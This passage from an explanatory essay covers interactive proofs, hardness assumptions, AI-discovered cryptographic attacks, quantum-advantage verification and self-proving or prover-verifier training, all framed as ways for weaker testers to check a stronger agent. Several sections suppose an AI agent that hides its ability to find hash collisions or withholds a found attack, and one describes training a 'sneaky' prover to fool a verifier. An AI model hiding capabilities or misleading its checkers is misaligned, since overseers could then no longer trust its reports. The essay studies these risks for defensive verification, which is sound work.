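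Micali's version requires no interaction between the prover and verifier. The prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses the result, in place of the verifier's coin flips, to choose positions. It then publishes the root and the pieces at those positions. The proof can convince everyone, unlike one in Yung's protocol, because anyone can repeat the hashing to confirm that the prover used the right positions.

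The disadvantage is that a cheating prover can now retry in private, whereas in Kilian's version the verifier sees every attempt. If a false proof would pass once in a trillion attempts, the prover can change a trivial detail, compute the new root, and try again until the chosen positions happen to miss the errors. At a billion tries per second, this takes about 17 minutes on average. Designers therefore add enough checks to reduce the chance to about 1 in 2¹²⁸. Even at 10²¹ tries per second, roughly the rate at which all the world's Bitcoin miners compute hashes, a false proof would then take about ten billion years to pass.

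Micali's version also assumes that the hash function's output is as good as random coin flips. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a popular type of proof based on sum-checks. They built a program that contains the hash function and showed how a cheating prover can get a false output of that program accepted. The attack doesn't work against the interactive version, which has statistical soundness.

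### What the assumption buys

The smallest modern succinct proofs are under 200 bytes, and a laptop can check one in a few milliseconds, even if the original computation was enormous. But they depend on elliptic curves and on setup data with a trapdoor that lets its holder forge proofs. A large quantum computer could work out the trapdoor from the public data. Proofs that depend only on hash functions use neither elliptic curves nor a trapdoor, but they are usually tens or hundreds of kilobytes long.

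The prover does most of the computation. Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, while running the model once takes a fraction of a second. The proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output, but the output may still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues designed protocols with each kind of soundness for a computation that consults an outside source and whose result doesn't change if a few replies are wrong. The number of rounds grows with the number of steps that must happen in sequence if soundness is statistical, but computational soundness needs only a fixed number of rounds, and the verifier's work then hardly depends on the number of steps.

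Short proofs need a hardness assumption because the root of a hash tree is much shorter than the proof it stands for. Many proofs therefore share each root, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. A commitment can bind even an unlimited prover, but only if it is at least as long as its contents. Keeping those contents secret then depends on the verifier having limited computing power, which is a safe assumption when the verifier is the weak party. The colouring protocol can use such commitments and have statistical soundness, but the verifier has to receive one for every point.

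For claims with long witnesses, there is probably no general way to get statistical soundness while sending far less than the witness. If there were, proofs that a formula has no solution could be much shorter than theorists expect.

### An agent that keeps quiet

Computational soundness assumes a limit on the agent's abilities, which the testers are trying to measure. Suppose they think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent can find collisions and would use them to cheat. Then the probability that it could get a false claim accepted is about one in 1,000, even if the protocol's official error is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Adding more checks to the protocol would not lower that probability.

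The testers may never learn that the agent can find hash collisions. They could offer a reward for a collision, since anyone can check one by hashing the two inputs. But an agent that wanted to deceive them would gain more by keeping its ability secret, and its false proofs would look just like honest ones.

People have kept such secrets too. In 1974 IBM's cryptographers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request, as IBM confirmed in 1994. Until academics rediscovered the method around 1990, outsiders who judged a cipher's strength from published attacks were missing one of the most important.

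### How secure do the assumptions look?

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, that collisions are hard to find, or that one-way functions exist at all. The 2016 blog post *Magic To Do* points out that even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough. It would show that no fast method solves every case of the hardest problems in NP, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every randomly chosen case. Factoring also probably isn't one of the hardest problems in NP. If P equals NP and somebody finds a practical algorithm, collisions will be easy to find and every argument based on hashing will fail, though the sum-check protocol will still be sound.

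The main evidence for a hardness assumption is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. But in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that a famous assumption was false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses like "x or y or not z" has a solution. It states that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Both companies' algorithms take about

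2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant, and for large enough n this is below 2^(cn) for any c.

Lance Fortnow had not checked the proof when he wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, but he thought it safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) also treat it as false, and show that many results that depended on it still hold, in slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis from 1990.

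The new algorithms wouldn't help anyone solve a real formula. If we take logarithms to base 2 and set C to 1, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97n, barely below the n for trying every setting. It doesn't fall below a third of n until the formula has more than 2⁸⁵⁰ variables. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, asked OpenAI whether the result affected encryption. The company had checked and was reasonably sure that it did not. Both companies date their discovery to 16 October. They announced it ten days later, and until then almost everyone else still believed the hypothesis.

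#### Quantum computers and lattices

A fast quantum algorithm for factoring and elliptic curves has existed since 1994, and all that is missing is a quantum computer large enough to run it. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number would take 20 million noisy quantum bits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million noisy quantum bits running for less than a week. The three-day design from 2026 needs far fewer, but of a special kind. The largest present machines have a few thousand noisy quantum bits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*.

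Governments are already replacing both systems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must use post-quantum methods to set up encryption keys on their most important systems by the end of 2030, and to sign data by the end of 2031. The main replacements, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

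On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for *module lattices*, not the fast way to factor that had been rumoured that month. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are built on these lattices, whose extra structure makes them more efficient. For lattices whose building blocks have size n, the algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This grows much more slowly than the number of steps in earlier attacks.

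The attack is impractical against the current standards, which keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a review group that cryptographers formed during the rumours, estimates that attacking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group still expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have further weaknesses, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

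Anthropic also reported that it found no better ordinary attacks on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counts the findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. This is reasonable if the model reported everything it found, but a model that was hiding an attack would have reported the same thing.

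People can't test the quantum attack by running it, as Ryan told the Wall Street Journal in a report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. They have to work through the mathematics instead.

#### HAWK and AES

An earlier result was easier to test. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising it was not a lattice specialist.

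| Version of HAWK | Estimated attack cost before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for practice attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's software can recover a HAWK-256 key on one large server in under four hours, so others can confirm that the attack works. The software cannot yet break the full-size versions, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. These figures come from GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*. HAWK's developer withdrew the algorithm from the competition, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

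The same model found a way to attack a weakened form of AES, the world's most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, so the full cipher is not in danger. The model at first declined to try because it considered further progress impossible, but it succeeded after a researcher encouraged it to look for new ideas. Nothing in The Decoder's account suggests that the model was hiding anything, but testers who had accepted its first opinion would have underestimated it.

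None of these results is an attack on a hash function, and hash functions are all that Kilian's protocol needs. The evidence so far suggests that no current AI system can find SHA-256 collisions, though it is limited to what the companies have published, and we have no such evidence about a supposed alien.

### Relying less on the agent's limits

One way to allow for an unknown agent is to estimate how much energy a brute-force attack would take. Good Bitcoin-mining chips use about 15 joules per trillion hashes. At that rate, 2¹²⁸ hashes would take about 5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in 13 seconds. No one on Earth could come close to supplying that much energy, but extraterrestrials who could harness a star might.

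A 512-bit hash function raises the required number of hashes to 2²⁵⁶. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computers erase bits constantly. Even if each hash erased only one bit, in a computer as cold as deep space, 2²⁵⁶ hashes would use the lifetime energy output of about 25 billion Suns.

The agent might know a better method than brute force. Quantum computers could in theory find a 512-bit collision in about 2¹⁷¹ steps, given an enormous memory. A flaw in the hash function could make the search far easier still. Finding a collision in the older function MD5 should have taken about 2⁶⁴ hashes. But in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in about an hour on a large computer, and a laptop can now find one in seconds.

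The verifier can guard against a flaw in one hash function by using two with unrelated designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and including both hashes at every point in the tree. To cheat, the prover then needs a single pair of inputs that collides under both. If the testers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent can break each function, and the two chances are independent, the chance that it can break both is one in a million. CIRG recommends a similar approach for encryption, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the agent has a practical way to solve every problem in NP, the chance that it can cheat is at least that high, however many functions the verifier combines.

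A time limit can also help, because a prover who wants to cheat in Kilian's protocol must find a collision before the conversation ends. Encryption lacks this protection, since someone who records an encrypted message today may be able to read it in twenty years. If the verifier picks a fresh hash function and allows ten minutes, an agent that needs a month to find a collision can't cheat. A time limit doesn't work for Micali's version, because the agent can take a month to prepare the proof before publishing it.

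Only proofs with statistical soundness fully solve this problem. If the witness is short enough to read, the verifier should read it. Otherwise it can use sum-checks, but it has to take part in every round, generate real randomness, and find a prover that can do the extra work. That may be too slow for checking thousands of routine computations by today's AI systems, and hashes are probably good enough for those. For a single claim that could do great harm if false, the slower method is worth using.

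## Has a weaker machine ever checked a stronger one?

A company that rents out a quantum computer over the internet could secretly be running a simulation on ordinary chips. The customer, who has only a laptop, receives strings of 0s and 1s and has to decide whether a quantum computer produced them. This is the closest practical case to testing an agent stronger than the tester, and laboratories have tried several ways to run such a test.

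A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*. Unlike a bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a *superposition* of both, and n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Measuring them gives one string at random and destroys the superposition. The computer's power comes from the steps before measurement, which can make useful strings likely and cancel out useless ones. A full description of 300 qubits can take 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, which is far too many to simulate directly.

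### Factoring and random circuits

The customer could ask the company to factor a large number. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes problems like this as ideal for demonstrating quantum power, but the device would have to be enormous. Hangleiter (2026) estimates in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that breaking real encryption would take billions of operations on thousands of *logical qubits*, each made of many physical qubits to allow error correction. Today's processors can perform thousands of operations before errors make the result unusable.

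Physicists therefore looked for a task that suited the machines they had. In *random-circuit sampling*, the tester picks a random sequence of quantum operations, called a circuit. The device runs the circuit repeatedly and returns the strings it measures. Some strings should come up more often than others, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without simulating the circuit. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that would have taken an ordinary computer an estimated 10,000 years.

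The usual score for such an experiment is

2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should return 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. A perfect device would score 4 × (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) − 1 = 0.84, and a device that returned random strings would score 0. For large random circuits, a perfect score is about 1.

To calculate the score, the tester has to simulate the circuit to get the ideal probabilities. Nobody could do this for the hardest circuits, so the teams estimated those scores from smaller or simpler circuits. A program could also cheat. In the two-qubit example, it would score 1.4 by always returning 00. Finding the most likely string is hard for a large circuit, but Hangleiter describes programs that break the circuit into easier pieces and get scores of the same order of magnitude as those in the experiments.

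Other researchers matched Google's 2019 samples on ordinary computers about two years later, and doing so now takes minutes. Nobody has matched most of the later experiments, which use up to 98 qubits. Hangleiter argues that the experiments together show a real quantum advantage, though fewer than half the researchers he informally polled agreed. His case is reasonable if we trust the people who ran the experiments, but the customer has no reason to trust the company.

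### Certified random numbers

A deadline can partly make up for the lack of a quick check. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent fresh random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum and asked for one string from each circuit. The replies took 2.154 seconds on average, within a limit of 2.2 seconds. The Frontier supercomputer would have needed 100.3 seconds to simulate each circuit. The team had set the pass mark at 0.3. In 2.2 seconds, Frontier could have done only enough of the simulation to score about 0.02, and a computer four times as powerful could have scored about 0.09.

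The researchers collected 30,010 strings and picked 1,522 at random to check afterwards, without a deadline. The checked strings scored 0.32. Checking them took the equivalent of about 35 hours of computing at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the combined speed of several supercomputers.

The team wanted random numbers that nobody could have prepared in advance, as a lottery might need. A dishonest company could save effort by simulating some circuits and using a quantum computer for the rest, but the simulated strings might not be random. The team therefore calculated the smallest number of genuine quantum samples that could have earned the pass mark, and used it to certify 71,313 random bits out of the 1.7 million they received. The guarantee covers only this way of cheating, by a company with limited computing power, and a customer with a laptop couldn't have done the checking.

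### Claws

*A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) describes a test whose result an ordinary computer can check quickly. The test relies on a *trapdoor claw-free function*, in which each output comes from two inputs. Such a pair is called a *claw*, and finding one is infeasible without the trapdoor.

Squaring modulo a product of two primes, as in Yung's protocol, is an example. For 77 = 7 × 11, the inputs 2 and 9 both give 4, because 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. All the numbers from 1 to 38 pair up this way, except multiples of 7 and 11. As in Yung's protocol, two such roots give the factors, which are the trapdoor. Here, 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11.

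A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of all the inputs, compute the function on it, and measure only the output. If the output is 4, the machine is left with a superposition of 2 and 9. It can then make one of two measurements:

- A direct measurement gives 2 or 9, with equal probability.
- An *interference measurement* gives a string d that selects some of the binary digits. Over the selected digits, 2 and 9 either both have an even number of 1s or both have an odd number.

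In binary, 2 is 000010 and 9 is 001001. The string 001010 selects the third and fifth digits. Each number has exactly one 1 among those digits, so the string is a correct answer. Either measurement destroys the superposition, so the machine can't perform both. If it starts again, it will probably get a different output.

The test goes like this:

1. The verifier creates a function with a trapdoor and sends the function to the device.
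2. The device sends back an output y, which commits it to a pair of inputs.
3. The verifier flips a coin and asks either for an input that gives y or for a string d.
4. The verifier checks an input by computing the function. It checks d by using the trapdoor to find both inputs and comparing the selected digits. A string of all zeros doesn't count.

A perfect quantum computer always passes. An ordinary computer can choose 9, send 4, and answer correctly if the verifier asks for an input. If the verifier asks for d, the computer has to guess and is right about half the time. So it passes 75% of the time, and passes 20 times in a row about once in 300 attempts.

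The proof uses *rewinding* to show that no ordinary program can do much better. We can save the state of any such program just after it sends y, ask for an input, restore the saved state, and ask for d. A program that is good at both questions would give us both answers for the same y. In Yung's protocol, Alice would similarly reveal a square root if she could answer both heads and tails. Rewinding doesn't work on a quantum computer because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or restore it after a measurement.

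The proof works only if getting both answers is infeasible, which is a stronger requirement than a claw being infeasible to find. Squaring isn't known to meet it. Brakerski and colleagues built a function that meets it, provided that *learning with errors*, the lattice problem of solving a large system of linear equations when each right-hand side is slightly wrong, is hard. They estimated that a test with a modest security margin would need about 2,000 qubits.

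The cryptographic assumption has to hold only against ordinary computers. A device that broke it by quantum means would be quantum, so it should pass. The test therefore avoids much of the problem of relying on limits that a powerful agent may not have. But an ordinary computer with a secret fast method would also pass, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it was quantum.

The same test can also certify random numbers, because if a device reliably finds d, the input it would return can't have been fixed in advance. This requires learning with errors to be hard even for the quantum device, but only while the test is running. The numbers are still random if somebody finds a way to solve the problem later.

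### A Bell test with one device

Kahanamoku-Meyer, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test*, found a way to use squaring after all, which takes fewer quantum operations. They adapted the *Bell test*, a game for two players who can't communicate. The players can win at most 75% of the time without entangled particles and about 85% with them. The new version tests a single device, and the cryptographic secret replaces the second player.

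The device commits to an output as before, and the verifier sometimes asks for an input. Otherwise, the verifier randomly selects some binary digit positions and sends them to the device. For each input in its superposition, the device records in one extra qubit whether the number of 1s in those positions is even or odd. It then makes an interference measurement on all the other qubits and reports the result. If the inputs 2 and 9 give the same even-or-odd result, the extra qubit is a definite 0 or 1. If they differ, it is in one of two superpositions. The verifier can use the trapdoor to work out which of these four states the qubit is in, but the device can't.

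The verifier then names one of two ways to measure the extra qubit. Whichever of the four states the qubit is in, one result of either measurement has a probability of about 85%, and the verifier accepts only that result. An ordinary program that always gives a correct input can pass this part at most 75% of the time.

The proof again uses rewinding. We get one input from the program, go back, and ask for both final measurements on the same selection of digits. If both answers are correct, they show whether the two inputs agree on that selection. If the program is right 80% of the time for each measurement, it is right about both at least 60% of the time, which is better than a coin flip. A standard decoding method can recover the second input from enough such hints. Since the two inputs give the factors, a program that scored well above 75% could be turned into a factoring program.

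About 2,600 repetitions are enough to distinguish 85% from 75% with a one-in-a-million chance of error either way. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues estimate that a convincing test needs about 1,000 qubits and 100,000 successive layers of operations.

### From testing the device to checking its answer

*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gave the first method for an ordinary computer to check the result of any efficient quantum computation by exchanging messages with the device that ran it.

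Before Mahadev's protocol, researchers knew that a verifier could check a quantum computation if it could measure qubits itself. The prover would prepare qubits that encode the whole computation, and the verifier would measure each one either directly or by interference. In Mahadev's protocol, the prover measures the qubits without knowing which kind of measurement the verifier has chosen.

For each qubit, the verifier sends a function that is one-to-one if it wants a direct measurement and two-to-one if it wants interference. The prover can't tell the two types apart. It applies the functions and returns the outputs as a commitment. The verifier then flips a coin to decide whether to ask for inputs that produce those outputs, which it checks, or to ask the prover to measure everything by interference and send the raw results. In the second case, the verifier uses the trapdoors to decode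 the results into the measurements it wanted. It ignores the raw result for a one-to-one function, because the commitment already fixed the answer.

*Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) explains that if a prover always passes on heads, there is a quantum state, independent of the verifier's choices, whose real measurement results no feasible computation could tell apart from the decoded ones. The verifier can therefore treat the decoded results as if it had measured the state itself. According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a false claim passes one run with probability at most 3/4. Requiring 48 passes in a row lowers this to about one in a million.

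In Mahadev's method, the prover needs only a quantum computer, whereas the sum-check protocol could require it to add up astronomically many terms. But Mahadev's method has only computational soundness, because it assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers. It therefore assumes a limit on the device being checked, whereas a test of whether a device is quantum assumes a limit on classical computers posing as quantum ones.

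### What laboratories have managed

So far, laboratories have run these interactive tests only at sizes small enough for an ordinary computer to fake the results easily. In *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*, Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021) ran both the learning-with-errors test and the squaring test with up to 11 qubits, each stored in a trapped ion. The device has to measure the output while keeping the rest of the superposition intact, but light from a measured ion can disturb its neighbours, so the team moved groups of ions about half a millimetre apart before measuring.

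The learning-with-errors version beat the limit for ordinary computers by more than six standard deviations in every case. The squaring version beat it by more than four, except when the number was 21. The team removed some errors by discarding runs that gave an impossible output. Because 21 is easy to factor, the experiment showed that a quantum computer can follow the protocol, but not that it can do anything an ordinary computer can't. Zhu and colleagues estimate that doing so would take about 1,600 qubits.

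*Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022) reports a similar small demonstration of checking an eight-qubit processor's result. The processor had to be considerably more accurate for this than for running the computation alone.

#### Hidden strings

Larger experiments have used other methods. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) proposed circuits that look random but return one hidden string far more often than any other. The tester builds the circuit around that string, so they can check an answer by comparing the two. The team ran such circuits on Quantinuum's 56-qubit machine and estimated that the largest would take an ordinary computer years, but warned that someone might find a weakness. In April 2026, Kremer and Dupuis showed how to find the hidden string efficiently on an ordinary computer in *Efficient Classical Simulation of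 Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*. Earlier attempts to hide a secret in a circuit had failed in much the same way.

*Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the idea could have a rigorous basis if quantum circuits could be securely scrambled without changing what they do. It also proposes an approach to scrambling them this way.

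In a different kind of experiment, published in 2025, Google's processor measured a physical quantity that a second quantum computer could confirm. That may be useful to physicists, but checking the result requires a second strong machine that the customer trusts.

#### IBM's certificate

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 15-minute quantum computation. They said that ordinary computers couldn't reproduce it and that they could certify its accuracy. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. They begin with a circuit made of *Clifford gates*, operations that ordinary computers can simulate, and measure how accurately the quantum computer runs it. They then insert *T gates*, which can make a circuit hard to simulate, but only where the circuit's built-in error checks can't detect them. This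 lets them show that the harder circuit is at most slightly less accurate than the easy one.

Other researchers soon simulated the first version, which had its qubits in a line, so the team rearranged them in a ring. The new circuit had 64 data qubits and 314 T gates. The device returned 1,389 strings in 14.5 minutes. The *fidelity*, or closeness to the ideal quantum state, was at least 0.349 out of 1.

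In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) produced the same number of strings on eight graphics processors in about the same time, with a fidelity of at least 0.908 (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*). They attribute the weakness to the error checks, which cover the early part of the circuit so well that only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 of its 73 layers. Late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit.

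| | IBM's quantum processor | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Fidelity, at least | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

IBM's team replied with a circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half. The methods of Qiu and colleagues cannot simulate this circuit, but it has fewer checks and a certified fidelity of only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues found no general law that makes checkable circuits easy to simulate, so a later design may avoid the problem.

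Even a circuit that nobody could simulate would not help the customer with a laptop, because the certificate depends on measurements made in the laboratory. Hangleiter points out that an experimenter could easily invent data that pass this kind of test. He writes that no experiment beyond the reach of ordinary computers has yet been verified using ordinary computation alone.

### Which of these conditions does an AI system meet?

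The claw tests have a sound basis partly because quantum theory predicts exactly what the device should be able to do, including the 85% success rate. Nobody has a comparable theory of superhuman intelligence. Tests of an AI system can have a similar basis only for tasks with an exact definition of success, such as factoring a number or writing a proof in a formal language.

The verifier also holds a trapdoor. People can give themselves a similar advantage over an AI system by building a problem around an answer they already know, but they usually want answers that nobody knows, such as a treatment for a disease. Mahadev's protocol can check a new answer because its trapdoors hide the verifier's choice of measurements instead of the answer. The verifier still needs quantum theory to work out what results those measurements should give.

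The hardness assumption transfers least well to AI. It separates quantum computers from ordinary ones, which researchers have studied for decades. An advanced AI system usually runs on ordinary computers, so if no ordinary computer can solve a problem, neither the AI nor an impostor could solve it. The AI differs from a weaker program in the methods it has found, and we don't know what those might be. Liu and colleagues knew how fast Frontier runs, but knowing the speed of an AI's hardware would not reveal its methods.

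Testers have one advantage when an AI runs on ordinary chips, because they can rewind it. If they control the computer, they can save the AI's state after it commits to an answer, then put different questions to identical copies without any copy seeing what the others were asked. In the claw proofs, rewinding is only a way to reason about a hypothetical cheater, but testers could actually rewind an AI. This would help them most with claims for which a false answer is hard to defend consistently.

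## Can AI models be made to prove their answers?

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that Merlin has every ability he needs. An AI model has only the abilities it learned in training, and it can learn to give correct answers without learning to prove them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can teach both. Their *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed verification algorithm that people wrote by hand and proved sound.

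They tried the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 1,386 and 1,050, the answer is 42. As proof, the model has to supply two multipliers that combine the inputs into the answer:

4 × 1,050 − 3 × 1,386 = 42

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 42 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both inputs also divides the left-hand side, which equals 42, so it can't be larger than 42. No wrong answer can pass both checks. For example, a model that answered 84 would fail because 84 doesn't divide 1,050, and one that answered 21 would fail because every such combination of 1,386 and 1,050 is a multiple of 42, so no multipliers give 21.

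### Two ways to train a prover

In *transcript learning*, the model trains on conversations in which the verifier accepted, and learns to produce the prover's side. An ordinary program can write these conversations if it can find the proofs. Otherwise, the trainers can start from a solution and build a problem around it, for example by multiplying two primes to make a factoring challenge. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the program that built the problems instead of learning to solve them.

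In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs. Whenever the verifier accepts, the trainers adjust the model's parameters to make that conversation more likely. The rule behind this is

∇ P(accept) = average of [A × ∇ log P(the model's messages)]

where A is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and ∇ gives the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. On average, then, each adjustment makes acceptance more likely, and the trainers need nothing from the verifier except its verdict. But a model that never gets a proof accepted never learns anything, so it needs some ability to begin with. According to Amit and colleagues, the "verifiable reward" training that developers now widely use on large language models is a version of this method.

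The model in the experiment had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not trained to prove |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

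The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find the multipliers. In the example, it first calculates 1,386 − 1,050 = 336 and then 1,050 − 3 × 336 = 42. Even models trained on only the first few steps could prove some answers that take more steps. Reinforcement learning took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for transcripts. The paper variously gives the starting point for reinforcement learning as 40%, 48% and 60%, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

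A verifier could have computed the answers itself instantly with Euclid's algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but it doesn't show a weak verifier using such a model to check an answer that the verifier couldn't have computed itself.

### Every input or most inputs

The verifier's soundness holds for every pair of numbers and every possible prover, while the model's 96% is an average over pairs like the ones it trained on. If a user asks about very different numbers, the model may fail much more often to prove its answers, but the verifier still won't accept a wrong one.

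For someone with a single important question, being able to check each answer is far more useful than a high average score. If a model is right 99.8% of the time, the user still can't tell which answers are wrong. With a self-proving model, the user can rely on any answer whose proof passes. In general, if the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model whose proofs pass with probability β must be right with probability at least β − s. For common divisors, s is zero.

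The user learns much less from a rejection. In the last row of the table, the verifier rejects 4% of the answers. Only 1.4% of all answers are wrong, so about two-thirds of the rejected ones are right but lack a valid proof. For the model trained on plain transcripts, 97% of the rejected answers are right.

Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning will succeed given enough examples, but the proof assumes that the training problem has a simple mathematical shape, which it doesn't for neural networks. In practice, people have to train a model and see how often it can prove its answers. Amit and colleagues' definition covers any problem with an interactive proof, including every problem in PSPACE. But each kind of problem needs its own verifier, and their methods train a separate model for each.

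### When the verifier is trained too

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. Whether a program matches an English description, for example, depends partly on what the description means. In a *prover–verifier game*, the verifier is also a neural network, which learns from labelled examples when to accept.

Cem Anil and three colleagues introduced these games in 2021, using small models and simple problems. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried them with language models on school mathematics. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster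 and Sedoc, 2026) says the solutions also became easier for people to check in a short time.

In the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the best strategies in that game may not form a sound proof system, and that a sound proof system may not be among the best strategies. In their version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds, and its score depends on its worst result instead of its average. They prove that when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can, the solutions of this game correspond to valid proof systems. However, training may not find such a solution, and a finite set of examples may not include the worst case.

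The researchers tried several versions of the game on two tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic, and they limited its network so that it couldn't always tell by itself. The verifier can succeed with the simple strategy of picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question one prover learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly, but the other versions of the game didn't help.

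The other task was closer to real work. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the prover and its smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best versions of the game improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from a weak comparison, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs. When the researchers corrected this in training, the lone verifier became much more accurate without any prover.

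Hammond and Adam-Day warn against taking their method as a guarantee of safety. They also note that it partly trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, which may make the stronger model better at manipulating people.

#### Why a trained verifier has no soundness theorem

We can prove that the common-divisor verifier is sound by using arithmetic to show what follows if its two checks succeed. A trained verifier's rule for accepting is spread over millions or billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to work out from them what it would do with every message a prover could send. Its designers therefore measure its accuracy on examples.

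Theory can turn such measurements into a limited guarantee. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that a verifier that agrees with enough labelled examples will probably have a low error rate on new examples from the same source. Suppose we have a million candidate verifiers and pick one that judges 2,000 random examples correctly. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of examples would get through this with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰. The chance that any such candidate gets through is therefore at most

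10⁶ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

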